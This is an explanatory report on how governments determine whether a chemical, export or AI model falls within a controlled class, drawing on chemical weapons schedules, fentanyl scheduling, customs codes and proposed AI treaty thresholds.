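# Deciding whether a chemical, an export or an AI model falls within a controlled class

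## What has to be decided, and by whom

Governments restrict the making, sale and export of many things that can do serious harm, including nerve agents, narcotic drugs, electronics and machine tools with both civilian and military uses, and lately some artificial intelligence (AI) models. They usually do this through a control list, an annex to a law or treaty that sets out what is restricted. Some entries on a control list name a single item, while others describe a kind of item and cover anything that fits the description, even something that nobody had made when legislators wrote the entry. The items that fit such a description form a controlled class, and a decision about whether a specific item belongs to that class is a determination. Most determinations are routine, but the hard ones can delay a cargo for months or send a person to prison.

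### Named entries and class entries

A named entry is a line that names one specific item. In chemical control lists, as Costanzi and Koblentz, a chemist and a biodefence scholar, explain, such a line gives one chemical name, without synonyms, and usually a CAS number, which the Chemical Abstracts Service assigns to one specific form of a substance. A class entry describes a whole family, typically as a fixed core of atoms with several positions where different groups of atoms may attach. The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules contain both kinds of entry. The Australia Group, in which more than 40 countries coordinate their export controls, had no class entries in its list of weapons precursors when Costanzi and Koblentz surveyed it: it named all 65 chemicals one by one. (A precursor is a chemical that goes into making another chemical, and it often has lawful uses of its own.)

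The US *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) placed "fentanyl-related substances" as a class in Schedule I, the strictest of the five US drug schedules. The class covers any substance that differs from fentanyl, a synthetic painkiller, by one or more of five kinds of change to the molecule, such as swapping one ring of atoms for another. It excludes substances that another entry already deals with. The Attorney General may publish a list of substances that fit the definition, but a substance that fits is controlled even if it is not on the list.

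Legislators write entries like this because naming each substance is slow. Traffickers can slightly alter the molecule of a known drug and sell the result, which is called an analogue. Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) officials told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, that even a temporary order against one new analogue typically took more than a year. According to GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), the DEA identified 26 new fentanyl analogues between 2016 and January 2018. In February 2018 the agency instead issued a temporary order against the whole class, which Congress then extended ten times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* (2025). The class potentially includes thousands of substances that the DEA has never come across.

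Whether the class entry deterred anyone is harder to establish. Police reports of fentanyl analogues without a named entry fell from 7,058 in 2016 and 2017 to 787 in the next two years, but most of that drop came from reclassification. Shortly before the order, the DEA had given 11 common analogues their own named entries, which removed them from the count. Adding their 5,065 reports back brings the later figure to about 5,850. GAO declined to name a cause for the remaining drop, partly because China introduced its own class-wide control in 2019.

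### Two questions in every determination

Whoever makes the determination has to measure what the item is and interpret whether it fits the wording of the entry. Interpretation is usually trivial for a named entry, but for a class entry both tasks can be hard, and it is possible to get one right and the other wrong.

A hypothetical law controls "solvent Q and any version of it carrying a chain of up to four carbon atoms". If a laboratory tests a drum at a port and its instrument shows a chain of four carbons when there are really five, the drum is wrongly placed in the class, even though the wording is clear and everyone reads it correctly. If the laboratory instead correctly finds four carbon atoms joined in a ring, two competent officials can disagree about whether a ring counts as a chain, and a better instrument won't settle the disagreement.

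Real measurement problems are similar to the invented one. GAO's *Street Drug Analysis* (2026) distinguishes detection, which shows that a drug is present, from identification, which shows which drug it is. To identify a drug, chemists usually need a reference standard, an authenticated sample of a known substance, to compare it with. They also have trouble telling apart isomers, which have the same chemical formula but different arrangements of atoms. The most common laboratory method cannot always distinguish para-fluorofentanyl from ortho-fluorofentanyl, two opioids that differ only in the position of one fluorine atom. A class entry that covers every position can make this easier, because the chemist does not have to establish where the atom is.

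It can be hard to decide which class an object belongs to even when the facts about it are clear. Customs services worldwide classify traded goods by Harmonized System (HS) codes, each of which corresponds to a verbal description. In the Federal Circuit's *Blue Sky The Color of Imagination, LLC v. United States* (2025), the goods were spiral-bound paper planners, and no material fact about them was in dispute. US customs classed them with miscellaneous stationery, while the importer called them calendars. The trade court rejected both answers and chose "diaries". The appeals court reversed that decision because it had held two decades earlier that a diary is for recording past events, while a planner is for future ones. It then sent the case back without choosing a class, so the classification was still unsettled four years after the importer sued in 2021.

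The Federal Circuit divides interpretation into two steps. A court first decides what the term means, which is a question of law and binds later cases. It then decides whether the goods fall within that meaning, which is a question of fact. A ruling on the meaning of "diary" therefore helps the next importer of planners, while a laboratory result on one drum is evidence only about that drum.

### The chain of deciders

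The maker of an item knows the most about it, including the recipe, the ingredients and the test records, and can take as long as it likes before selling. But it may know little about control lists. The exporter knows the buyer and the paperwork, and must put a code and a description on the declaration before the goods leave. In self-classification, the owner or exporter decides which control entry, if any, covers the item. An exporter in doubt can ask the government for a classification ruling, which is a formal answer to the same question.

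A customs officer has the declaration, the package and perhaps a handheld scanner. GAO found that portable scanners can be less accurate than laboratory instruments, partly because untrained users make mistakes such as overloading the sample. Under the US statute, customs has five days to release or detain goods presented for examination and 30 days to reach a final decision. If it doesn't decide in that time, the law treats the goods as refused. A laboratory has better instruments and more time, but often receives only a sample, with no background information. DEA laboratories analyse most evidence within 28 days. If the substance is new, a commercial supplier may need up to a few months to produce a reference standard.

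An inspector working under a treaty or a licence sees the plant, the equipment and the records, but only during a visit. A licensing office sees the application and can consult specialists elsewhere in government. It has to classify the item and also decide whether the transaction may go ahead. A court comes last, hears whatever both sides bring, and may take years, as with the planners.

One shipment shows how these people depend on each other. In November 2023, UniChem imported a consignment of 7-keto DHEA, a compound related to a human hormone, and customs detained it for lack of a controlled-substance declaration. According to the US Court of International Trade, a customs laboratory took nine weeks to identify the substance, reporting on 10 January 2024 that it was presumptively what UniChem had declared. The DEA did not tell customs until 18 June that it "believes" the compound is an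 anabolic steroid, a class in Schedule III. Customs seized the goods in September, ten months after detaining them. By then the parties were in court over who had been entitled to decide. The government argued that it was the DEA, but the court held that the statute gives the decision on admission to customs, whose 30-day deadline had passed the previous December.

### Two kinds of error, and who pays

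A false positive is a decision that an item belongs to a controlled class when it does not, and a false negative is a decision that an item does not belong when it does.

Both differ from a badly drawn entry, and the history of one substance, benzylfentanyl, shows the difference. In 1985 the DEA put it under temporary control because its structure resembled that of controlled drugs. A year later the agency removed it, having found no evidence that anyone could abuse it. The mistake there lay in the list, since anyone who applied the 1985 entry to benzylfentanyl applied it correctly. When the DEA wrote its class-wide order in 2018, it drafted the definition to leave benzylfentanyl out. Even so, a civil rights or criminal justice group told GAO of at least three people whom prosecutors had since charged with Schedule I offences involving it, in one instance seeking the mandatory minimum sentence.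 If the group's account is right, those charges were false positives in the strict sense. (Benzylfentanyl has been a regulated precursor of fentanyl since 2020, but that is a different entry with different rules.)

Nobody knows how many of the substances in the 2018 class are harmless. By March 2021, federal health officials had analysed 15 of them and found that all had a high potential for abuse. But those 15 had already turned up in forensic laboratories, so somebody had thought them worth selling. That makes them a poor guide to the thousands of substances in the class that nobody has made.

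A false positive first harms the item's owner, through delay, lost goods or prosecution. UniChem had to wait for two other shipments until the DEA concluded that they contained nothing controlled and Customs released them. False positives also burden researchers, because work on a Schedule I substance requires a special registration. A false negative harms people who had no part in the decision, such as the buyer of a street drug containing carfentanil, a fentanyl analogue with an estimated 10,000 times the potency of morphine. False positives are also easier to notice, because an importer with detained goods has every reason to complain and sue, while a controlled item that passes as an ordinary one leaves no file. Records of disputes will therefore show more false positives than false negatives, whatever the true proportions.

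### The same problem for AI models

An AI treaty could include an annex of capability categories, which are classes of models defined by what they can do, such as hacking at a certain level of skill. Someone would then have to decide whether a particular model belongs to one of them.

Drafters of AI agreements have so far mostly preferred to measure training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four set thresholds, all in terms of computing, and the level above which they would prohibit training runs varies a thousandfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, a technical body could change the thresholds, inspectors would check training code against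 a list of approved techniques, and a government that discovered a run above the threshold would have to report and halt it. Thresholds of this kind need regular revision, as *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes in its review of such proposals, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a given model.

A capability category would target the danger itself, but it would make it harder both to measure a model and to decide whether the wording covers it. An entry might cover "models able to break into well-defended computer networks without human help". The measurement depends on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to draw out the most a model can do, and too little effort can make a dangerous model look safe. The wording also needs interpretation. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of twenty, after a person has restarted it twice, someone has to decide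 whether that counts as "able" and as "without human help".

The item also changes after the determination, when someone makes a derived model, which is a model or system made from another one. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, while distillation trains one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires similar abilities. Scaffolding extends what an unchanged model can do by adding software around it, such as tools, memory and loops that let it act repeatedly. Fewer people decide whether a model is controlled than decide for a drum of solvent, because a model can cross a border as a file without passing a customs officer.

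In the United States, a June 2026 executive order provides for government review of frontier models before release. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) asks what makes a model "covered", how long review may last and how a developer can contest the result. She wants developers to be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will review their model. She also wants models tested for dangerous capabilities, with compute used only as a first screen. These two aims are in tension, because a finished model cannot be tested before its training ends. A restriction, whether or not it is correct, also affects many people besides the developer. De Mooy writes that when an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days in 2026, every downstream customer was affected.

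### Who should decide, and where the views part

Some people would classify chemicals by molecular structure, using a written pattern that a chemist or a computer program can check against any molecule, including a new one. Others prefer lists, because a border officer can match a name or a number but cannot analyse a molecule. Others would leave the decision to experts and accept a looser test, such as the one in the US analogue law, which the Congressional Research Service describes as whether a substance is "substantially similar" in structure to a controlled drug and similar in effect. Others would have owners classify their own items first, because they know them best, with the state ruling on request and punishing mistakes. For AI models, some would use training compute, because a developer can know the number in advance. Others would test a model's capabilities, because they consider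 compute at best a proxy for what the model can do.

These views differ on four points. Chemists disagree about how far a laboratory can identify a new substance without a reference standard. If it can't, a class entry that covers substances not yet made is of little use at the border. It is uncertain whether AI evaluations are reliable enough to settle a disputed classification. A rule is also needed on whether a derived model inherits the status of the model it came from or is classified afresh. Lastly, states differ enormously in what they can measure. Even in the United States, GAO found that a customs laboratory in Nogales, Arizona, on the Mexican border, had only one instrument of the standard type. When it breaks down, the samples go to another laboratory.

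## Letting molecular structure decide

A molecule is a set of atoms joined in a particular arrangement, which chemists can write down completely. If a treaty also defines its controlled classes as arrangements of atoms, deciding whether a chemical belongs to one means comparing two drawings. People who compare them correctly will agree, wherever they work and whatever the seller calls the product. The comparison works just as well for a substance that nobody has made yet. This is the main argument for letting structure alone decide, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 and binding on 193 states, comes close to doing so.

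A second argument is that substances with closely related structures often act on the body in similar ways, so a class defined by structure tends to contain substances that are dangerous for the same reason. Costanzi, Koblentz and Cupitt (2020), in *Leveraging Cheminformatics to Bolster the Control of Chemical Warfare Agents*, point out that drug companies rely on this similarity too. Drug patents commonly claim a whole family of related molecules so that rivals cannot sell near-copies, and drafters of weapons treaties have at least as much reason to worry about near-copies.

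### The three schedules

The convention's Annex on Chemicals contains three lists, called schedules. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, explains them in its guide for diplomats, *Scheduled chemicals and riot control agents* (2024). Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use, many of which states have developed or used as weapons. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry may make in large commercial quantities. Part A of each schedule lists toxic chemicals and part B lists precursors.

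A chemical's schedule determines what its owner and government must do, so putting it in the wrong schedule can matter almost as much as leaving it out. Under the rules collected in OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022), a state must normally give 30 days' notice before it transfers any quantity of a Schedule 1 chemical to another member, and it may not transfer one to a non-member at all. A plant that works with a Schedule 2 chemical must be declared only if the amount exceeds 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical. For Schedule 3 chemicals, the threshold is 30 tonnes of production a year.

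The convention's definition of a chemical weapon covers every toxic chemical and precursor, whether or not the schedules list it, except those held for permitted purposes and in suitable types and quantities. The schedules determine who must file declarations and admit inspectors. This makes a rigid structural test much easier to defend, because a gap in the schedules' wording does not make it legal to use a toxic chemical as a weapon.

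### A fixed core with variable groups

Chemists and patent lawyers draw a family of chemicals as a Markush structure, a diagram of the part that all members share, with placeholders where they differ and a list of what each placeholder may stand for. Entry 2B10, in part B of Schedule 2, is small enough to work through by hand. It covers N,N-dialkyl aminoethyl-2-chlorides and their protonated salts, and lists in brackets the four groups that "dialkyl" may refer to.

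The core is a short chain with a nitrogen atom at one end and a chlorine atom at the other. The nitrogen has two positions free, and each must hold one of four small groups made of carbon and hydrogen: methyl, ethyl, straight-chain propyl or branched propyl. If the order mattered, there would be 4 × 4 = 16 combinations. But the two positions are interchangeable, so methyl with ethyl is the same molecule as ethyl with methyl. Four of the 16 combinations have the same group twice, and the other 12 are six molecules counted twice each. That leaves 4 + 6 = 10 members, or 4 × 5/2. (The protonated salts, which form when one of these molecules picks up a hydrogen ion, come on top.)

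The entry doesn't name any of the ten or give their CAS numbers, so a reader has to work them out. The count is ten because the OPCW guide includes any combination of the permitted groups unless an entry expressly exempts it. If "dialkyl" meant the same group twice, the family would have only four members. The member states adopted another convention in 1997, under which the names of groups are taken literally, so a methyl group with a hydrogen replaced by some other atom no longer counts as "methyl". People had to choose these conventions, since the drawing could not have supplied them, but the same conventions apply to every molecule.

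The Australia Group's list includes only one of the ten. When Syria joined the convention in 2013, it declared 25 tons of another, which was not on the list but was nearly identical to the listed chemical. Costanzi and colleagues suggest that Syria may have turned to it after having trouble obtaining the listed one.

Other families are far larger. The first entry in Schedule 1 covers molecules with one of the same four groups in one position and any alkyl group of up to ten carbon atoms in another. An alkyl group consists only of carbon and hydrogen joined by single bonds. There are 879 alkyl groups within that limit, not counting rings or differences in spatial arrangement, which gives 4 × 879 = 3,516 members. The entry also includes rings, so the true number is higher.

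### Where names and registry numbers fail

The Australia Group names only one member of 2B10, which it lists as N,N-diisopropyl-(beta)-aminoethyl chloride. A supplier could just as correctly call it N-(2-chloroethyl)-N-(1-methylethyl)-2-propanamine. A clerk who searches the list for the second name will find nothing and may conclude that the chemical is uncontrolled. Costanzi and colleagues give two more names, and there are others.

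A CAS number solves the problem of synonyms, because all the names of one substance lead to the same number. But different forms of a substance have different numbers. When Costanzi and colleagues looked up this precursor in SciFinder, a large chemical database, they found nine entries with nine numbers. One was the plain form that the Australia Group lists. The others were an ordinary salt, a complex with a cobalt compound, and six isotope-labelled versions. (Isotopes are atoms of the same element with different masses, and researchers put rare ones into a molecule to trace it.) An officer with only the listed number would miss the other eight.

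Some forms have no CAS number. The Chemical Abstracts Service assigns one only after a substance has appeared in the scientific or patent literature, so a newly invented member of a family will not have one. This makes the numbers least useful for the substances that class entries exist to catch. Mixtures cause a different problem, because a mixture can have its own CAS number. Two mixtures that past weapons programmes used have numbers that are not in the schedules, even though the schedules list every ingredient.

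### The 2016 advice

By the mid-2010s these were practical questions, because it had become unclear how states should declare certain variants of scheduled chemicals. The Director-General of the OPCW referred the matter to its Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of 25 independent experts.

One of the puzzles concerned sarin, a Schedule 1 nerve agent, with deuterium, a heavier isotope of hydrogen, in place of some of its hydrogen atoms. Some people had argued that "methyl" means a carbon atom with three ordinary hydrogens, so sarin with deuterium in one part of the molecule belonged in Schedule 2, and sarin with deuterium in another part belonged in no schedule. If they were right, a plant handling the Schedule 2 version would have to be declared only if it handled more than a tonne in a year. Everyone agreed on what the molecules were and disagreed only about how literally to take the word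 "methyl".

In its *Response to the Director-General's Request to the Scientific Advisory Board* (2016), the OPCW Scientific Advisory Board answered that the parent structure determines whether a chemical is in a schedule. If a chemical is in a schedule, so are all its isotope-labelled forms and all its stereoisomers, whatever their CAS numbers. (Stereoisomers have the same atoms joined in the same order but arranged differently in space.) The board thought CAS numbers could help with declarations but should not determine which chemicals are in a schedule.

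The board reasoned that changing an isotope is the smallest change anyone can make to a molecule. It barely affects the chemistry, so the labelled agent is presumably as hazardous as the ordinary one. Moreover, ordinary samples are already mixtures of isotopes. In pure sulfur mustard, a blister agent, about 5 per cent of the molecules contain a heavier sulfur atom than usual, so a rule that excluded heavier versions would exclude part of every batch. The board made a similar point about sarin's two mirror-image forms. The listed CAS number refers to a roughly equal mixture of them, but each has a different number when separated. The board's main fear was that a strict reading of CAS numbers would let a state stockpile labelled agents and claim to be complying with the treaty. It also thought there were far too many possible variants to list.

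The argument is more persuasive for isotopes than for stereoisomers, which can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. The board's table includes a nerve agent with four spatial forms, and the dose that kills half of a group of mice is more than a hundred times higher for the least toxic form than for the most toxic. A rule based on the parent structure treats all four alike. The board accepted this sort of imprecision for BZ, an incapacitating agent, because both of its forms affect people and a producer may well end up with both. The imprecision probably does little harm in practice, since labelled and separated forms exist mainly in small amounts in research laboratories. The same rule would be harder to justify for a family whose weaker members had a large commercial market.

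### Did states follow it?

*Advice from the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (Timperley, Forman and colleagues, 2018) describes how the United Kingdom changed its licensing of Schedule 1 chemicals in April 2017. British officials now look at a chemical's molecular structure, so isotope-labelled forms, stereoisomers and salts may need a licence even if the schedule does not mention them. The board's advice influenced the change, as did advice from government scientists and lawyers and a consultation with those affected. The government also had to make exemptions, because the rule could otherwise have obstructed the supply of test kits for shellfish poisoning, some cancer treatments, and the handling of contaminated clothing and environmental samples.

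The position of the member states as a body is less clear. When the board repeated its advice in 2018 for a conference reviewing the convention, it softened its 2016 statement that CAS numbers "should not be used as the means to identify a chemical" to say only that they "are not the only means". The OPCW guide of November 2024 uses the softer wording and still presents the point as the board's advice, citing the board's 2016 paper and mentioning no decision by member states.

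The OPCW treats salts in the opposite way to what a general structural rule would suggest. A few Schedule 1 entries expressly include the salts of the chemicals they describe. According to the OPCW handbook, salts that the annex does not mention are not currently Schedule 1 chemicals, and states need not declare them, although the organisation's Executive Council may reconsider particular cases. Timperley and colleagues note that the board has advised the opposite. A salt of saxitoxin, a shellfish toxin in Schedule 1, therefore falls under British licensing but not under the OPCW's declaration rules, even if a laboratory has identified it correctly.

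It is hard to decide by structure alone whether a substance is controlled, because a salt, a mirror-image form and an isotope-labelled form all differ physically from the listed chemical. Calling them "the same structure" means choosing which differences to ignore. Chemists can measure how much each difference affects a substance's behaviour, but the authority that runs the list has to decide how large an effect takes a substance outside the listing.

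Ricin, a poison from the castor bean, needed a more elaborate definition because it is a protein that occurs in slightly different versions, so no single structural drawing fits all of them. In 2009 the board proposed a definition based on the feature that makes the protein toxic, two chains held together by one particular kind of bond. Natural variants count, and so do artificial ones designed to keep or increase the toxicity. If the bond is broken, the separate chains are no longer ricin. The OPCW recommends this definition to states. The definition is mostly structural, but whether an artificial variant counts also depends on what its maker designed it to do.

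### Mixtures and small amounts

Most industrial chemicals are shipped in mixtures, where concentration matters as well as structure. The OPCW rules on transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals apply at any concentration. Mixtures with 1 per cent or less of a toxic chemical from part A of Schedule 2 need no declaration, and those with between 1 and 10 per cent need none if the yearly amount stays below a set limit. For Schedule 3 chemicals and the precursors in Schedule 2, the cut-off is 30 per cent.

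A fixed concentration cut-off produces some odd results. If a country's only trade in a Schedule 3 chemical in one year is 100 tonnes of a 40 per cent mixture, it has traded 40 tonnes of the chemical, which is above the 30-tonne threshold, so it must declare it. If it had instead imported 1,000 tonnes of a 30 per cent mixture, it would have received 300 tonnes of the chemical and had nothing to declare. The chemical belongs to the schedule in both cases. The cut-off determines only whether its presence triggers a duty, and the states set it by weighing the risk that someone could recover the chemical from the mixture against the burden on industry.

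Not every country applies the agreed concentration limits. The OPCW lists these differences among the reasons why one state's declared exports often don't match another's declared imports.

### New families, and lists that cannot be finished

A family entry covers a new substance only if it resembles the ones its drafters had in mind. For more than two decades the schedules did not include the Novichok agents, nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. In March 2018 one of them poisoned Sergei and Julia Skripal in Salisbury, England. In November 2019 the member states agreed to add such agents to Schedule 1, the first change to the annex since the convention came into force.

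They adopted two proposals. One, from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands, described two large Novichok families. The other, from Russia, overlapped with it and added another Novichok agent by name and a group of unrelated nerve agents called carbamates. The OPCW counts the result as three new families and one individual chemical. So even in a treaty that favours class entries, drafters sometimes need to name a substance that they know about but have not fitted into a family.

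The episode is evidence against relying on structural entries to anticipate new weapons, since a known group of agents stayed off the list until after someone had used one. It also shows why the convention's broader definition matters, because the attack in Salisbury involved a chemical weapon even though no schedule listed the agent. When the states did act, they could cover two families at once, without waiting for each variant to appear.

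The OPCW publishes the Handbook on Chemicals, a catalogue of what states have declared, to help people find individual chemicals. NACWC's *Handbook on Chemicals*, from India's national authority for the convention, summarises the latest edition. Published in 2024, it contains 2,236 chemicals declared between 1997 and the end of 2023. That is 93 more than the 2022 edition, and 84 of the additions are Schedule 1 chemicals newly added to the annex. A larger online database holds 35,942 scheduled chemicals, including all those in the handbook, so states have declared about 6 per cent of them.

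Neither catalogue can ever be complete. OPCW's *Scheduled Chemicals Database 2022* (2022) says in its introduction that the nature of the families makes an exhaustive list impossible. Entry 2B04, for example, covers chemicals, other than those in Schedule 1 and one named pesticide, that have a phosphorus atom bonded to one methyl, ethyl or propyl group and to no other carbon atom. The rest of the molecule can be almost anything, so the chemicals it covers can't all be listed. Any chemical in the database is scheduled, but one that is missing may be scheduled too.

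### Matching by software

One way to tell whether a molecule belongs to a controlled family is to test its structure against the family's description. This is slow even for a trained chemist and generally impossible for a customs officer, so Costanzi, Koblentz and Cupitt proposed software to do it automatically. Drug companies already had two commercial programs that check molecules against narcotics laws, which came out of a project by the Pistoia Alliance, an industry group. With Canadian funding, the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, and Costanzi's group at American University built a prototype that checks molecules against chemical weapons controls, described in *The Nonproliferation Cheminformatics Compliance Tool (NCCT) Proof-of-Concept* (Stimson Center, 2023).

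Suppose an officer enters the hydrochloride salt of the precursor discussed above, under the name that is not on the Australia Group's list. The software first converts the name into a structure, a record of which atoms are present and how they connect. It can also start from a CAS number, a structural code or a drawing. It then standardises the structure, which in the design Costanzi and colleagues proposed means treating salts, stereoisomers, isotope-labelled forms and tautomers as equivalent to their parent. Tautomers are forms of a molecule that rapidly turn into one another as an atom, usually hydrogen, changes position. The nine registry entries would all lead to one structure.

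The software then compares the chemical's structure with each entry. For a named entry, it checks whether the two structures are identical, and here it finds the Australia Group's precursor under its other name. For a family, it looks for the core and then checks the group at each variable position. For 2B10, it finds the nitrogen, the short chain and the chlorine, and both groups on the nitrogen are branched propyl, one of the four permitted. The chemical therefore matches, and the software needs no list of the family's members to establish this. The prototype's database covers eight control lists, including the convention's schedules, the Australia Group's precursors and several sets of sanctions against Russia and Syria.

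Standardising also builds a legal choice into the program. If the software treats every salt as its parent compound, it will flag the saxitoxin salt as a Schedule 1 chemical, which is correct for British licensing but wrong for a declaration to the OPCW. A program used in several countries would need different settings for different laws.

An AI treaty could borrow the practice of stating in advance which differences do not count, for example whether compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware leaves it the same item. But matching by structure would not work for AI models. The numbers that make up a model are an exact record of it, as a structural diagram is of a molecule, but nobody can tell from them whether the model fits a description like "able to break into well-defended networks", so evaluators have to run it and observe what it does.

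In 2022 a Canadian response team used the prototype on a laptop during a simulated chemical emergency, according to Stimson Center's *The Nonproliferation Compliance Cheminformatics Tool (NCCT) Moves to Field Testing*. The developers also tried it on real customs declarations, selected at random and stripped of identifying details, as they report in Stimson Center's *Software Tools for Strategic Chemical Trade Control Enforcement* (2024). They concluded that it could quickly find matches "under the right circumstances" but was not ready for officers to use directly. Their accounts give no figures for how often it found or missed a controlled chemical, so the trials show that the method can work but give little indication of how reliable it would be at a port.

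Most of the problems arose before the comparison started. The prototype could not pick out the chemical's name from the other text on a declaration or process many declarations at once. It was also poor at converting names and CAS numbers into structures, and users had to search outside databases to find an input it would accept. The Stimson Center team planned a web-based version to fix these faults. But at its 2024 workshops, with participants who included customs and trade-control officials from 13 countries, some emphasised that such tools must also work without an internet connection. They also wanted the check to happen when a shipper files the documents, since an officer at the border has very little time.

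Better software would still depend on the declaration being true. If a drum's papers name a harmless solvent, the program will correctly report that the solvent is uncontrolled, whatever the drum contains. To discover the lie, someone has to open the drum and analyse a sample, as the OPCW's inspectors do.

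## Giving border officers names and numbers

Customs officers can open only a few of the drums that pass them. They judge the rest by the paperwork, usually within minutes and without a degree in chemistry. Under these conditions, an officer can compare a CAS number on an invoice with those on a list, but can't work out whether a molecule has the right core with a permitted group in every position.

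The main reason to name every item on a control list is to give border officers names and numbers to check, and even critics of such lists accept this reason. In *Expanding the Australia Group's chemical weapons precursors control list*, Costanzi, Koblentz and Cupitt (2023) propose adding families of chemicals to one such list, but they concede that export control officers typically know little chemistry and work under pressure to keep trade moving. In one of their examples, an officer who has the correct name and CAS number of a chemical in 2B10, the family of ten precursors discussed above, would find it virtually impossible to tell that the chemical belongs to that family.

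Names and numbers also make the law easier to obey. A shipping clerk can do the same check as the border officer before the goods leave the factory. Two officers in different countries who look up the same number will get the same answer, and a prosecutor can point to the exact line that an exporter ignored.

### What the Australia Group lists

The Australia Group writes its list of weapons precursors this way, and many countries outside the group also use its lists (Australia Group, 2026). The precursor list has grown from the 65 chemicals mentioned earlier to 91 in the group's *Export Control List* (2025), and it still contains no chemical families.

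Of the first 65 entries on the Australia Group's list, 25 are in none of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. They include sodium fluoride and sodium cyanide, which industry uses in bulk. Naming these two salts lets the group control them without controlling every other fluoride and cyanide on the market. A small group of like-minded governments can also change its list quickly. When the convention's members added the Novichok agents to Schedule 1, they left out the precursors, and the Australia Group listed 24 of those soon afterwards.

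The list's technical note limits how far anyone can rely on the numbers. Chemicals with the same structural formula as a listed one, such as isotope-labelled forms and stereoisomers, are controlled whatever their name or CAS number. The numbers are there to help people find the right entry. If an officer finds a match, the declared chemical is controlled, but the lack of a match proves much less. (The group lists some salts separately, including four hydrochlorides.)

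An AI treaty could name individual models in the same way. Anyone holding a model's file can compute a hash, a short number derived from the contents, and compare it with a listed one in seconds. But changing a single value in the file gives a different hash, and developers revise their models often. A list of hashes would therefore identify little beyond exact copies, and the lack of a match would be even weaker evidence that an item isn't controlled than it is for a chemical.

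### The proposal to add families

Costanzi and colleagues illustrate the gaps in the list with the amidines, one group of Novichok precursors. The list includes 17 of them, but Schedule 1 describes the corresponding agents much more broadly, which leaves many possible precursors unlisted. Four of the missing chemicals had never appeared in the scientific literature and had no CAS number to list, but a family entry would have covered them.

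Costanzi and colleagues would try out the idea on the amidines. These chemicals have no significant commercial use and laboratories handle only small amounts, so a broad entry would affect few companies. The proposal is harder to defend for the many other precursors that have large lawful markets. Costanzi and colleagues accept that a family must include every chemical of concern without extending to low-risk ones.

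The proposal for helping officers apply family entries relies on the structure-matching software described in the previous section. It would also have suppliers add a structural identifier, a line of text that encodes the molecule, to the safety data sheets for hazardous chemicals. An officer could enter the identifier into the software without understanding it. In a test with an isotope-labelled precursor, the software could not convert the chemical's name or CAS number into a structure, but it could convert its structural identifiers.

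A list can also describe a family of chemicals and name some of its members, as the first entry in Schedule 1 does with sarin and soman. The Australia Group could do the same, making the family the legal rule and listing its known members for officers. Officers would probably stop only the named chemicals, but a licensing office with time to consult a chemist could still apply the family rule, as could a court judging an exporter who shipped an unnamed member.

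### A shipment of triethanolamine

Triethanolamine is an ingredient in shampoos and household cleaners and a precursor of nitrogen mustard, a blister agent, as OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals* explains. It is in Schedule 3 and on the Australia Group's list. Suppose a manufacturer exports twenty drums of it to a cosmetics company.

The exporter files a declaration that describes the goods and gives the quantity, sender, recipient and HS code. The customs computer uses the code to work out the duty and to check whether goods of that kind may need a licence. Risk-profiling software then weighs the code with other details, such as the route and the companies' records, and selects some shipments for a closer look. Most of the others go through without an officer reading the file.

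If the software selects the drums, an officer reads the invoice, the safety data sheet and any licence, and looks up the CAS number. The destination also matters. Rautenbach and Kumar's *Chemical Weapons Convention* explains that members of the convention may not send Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members. They may send Schedule 3 chemicals, such as triethanolamine, only if the receiving state certifies, among other things, that the recipients will use them for permitted purposes and not pass them on. If the drums don't match the papers, the officer may test the contents on the spot and send a sample to a laboratory if doubts remain.

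A named entry is most useful when the officer reads the documents. By then the software has already let most shipments through, based largely on the HS code.

### Why one code covers many chemicals

About 200 countries and economies use the Harmonized System, according to *Amendments to HS 2027* (2022) by the World Customs Organization, which maintains the system. The next edition, due in January 2028, will have 5,852 subheadings for all traded goods, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reports in *Classification Changes Accepted for Implementation in 2028*. The OPCW's database alone holds about six times as many scheduled chemicals, so most of them have to share a code with other goods.

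In the 1990s, a single Harmonized System subheading, 2931.00, covered the sarin family, several other chemical weapons and many ordinary compounds. An officer who saw only the code could not tell which of these a shipment contained. The WCO's *Recommendation of the Customs Co-operation Council* (1996) asked governments to divide such subheadings in their national tariffs, because amending the Harmonized System itself would take several years. For 2931.00, it suggested separate lines for the controlled chemicals and families, followed by a line for everything else.

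Dedicated international codes came later. According to WCO's *Amendments to the HS Nomenclature*, the 2017 edition introduced subheadings for specific chemicals under the convention, and WCO added more in 2022. With a dedicated code, a customs computer can flag a chemical without interpreting the description, and governments can compare their trade figures. Both uses depend on the exporter choosing the right code.

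A customs code also doesn't determine whether a chemical is controlled, as a dispute in 2001 showed. The OPCW had asked the WCO to confirm the codes of 932 chemicals in the OPCW's handbook. The WCO's *Classification of Certain Chemical Products Relating to the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2001) records that the European Community objected to certain salts, which it believed were not in the schedules, and that Japan wanted 11 products removed. The OPCW's staff replied that member states disagreed about the salts and that the handbook had no legal status. The WCO's staff recommended assigning codes to all the chemicals anyway, as technical advice that took neither side in the dispute.

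### Exports and imports that do not match

Each year, members of the convention tell the OPCW how much of each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical they sent to and received from every other country. The OPCW compares the two sides' figures. For 2023, it counted 1,613 transfers between members, 807 of them above the declaration thresholds (OPCW, 2025). In 567 of those 807 transfers (70 per cent), one side had reported nothing or the two amounts differed by more than the threshold.

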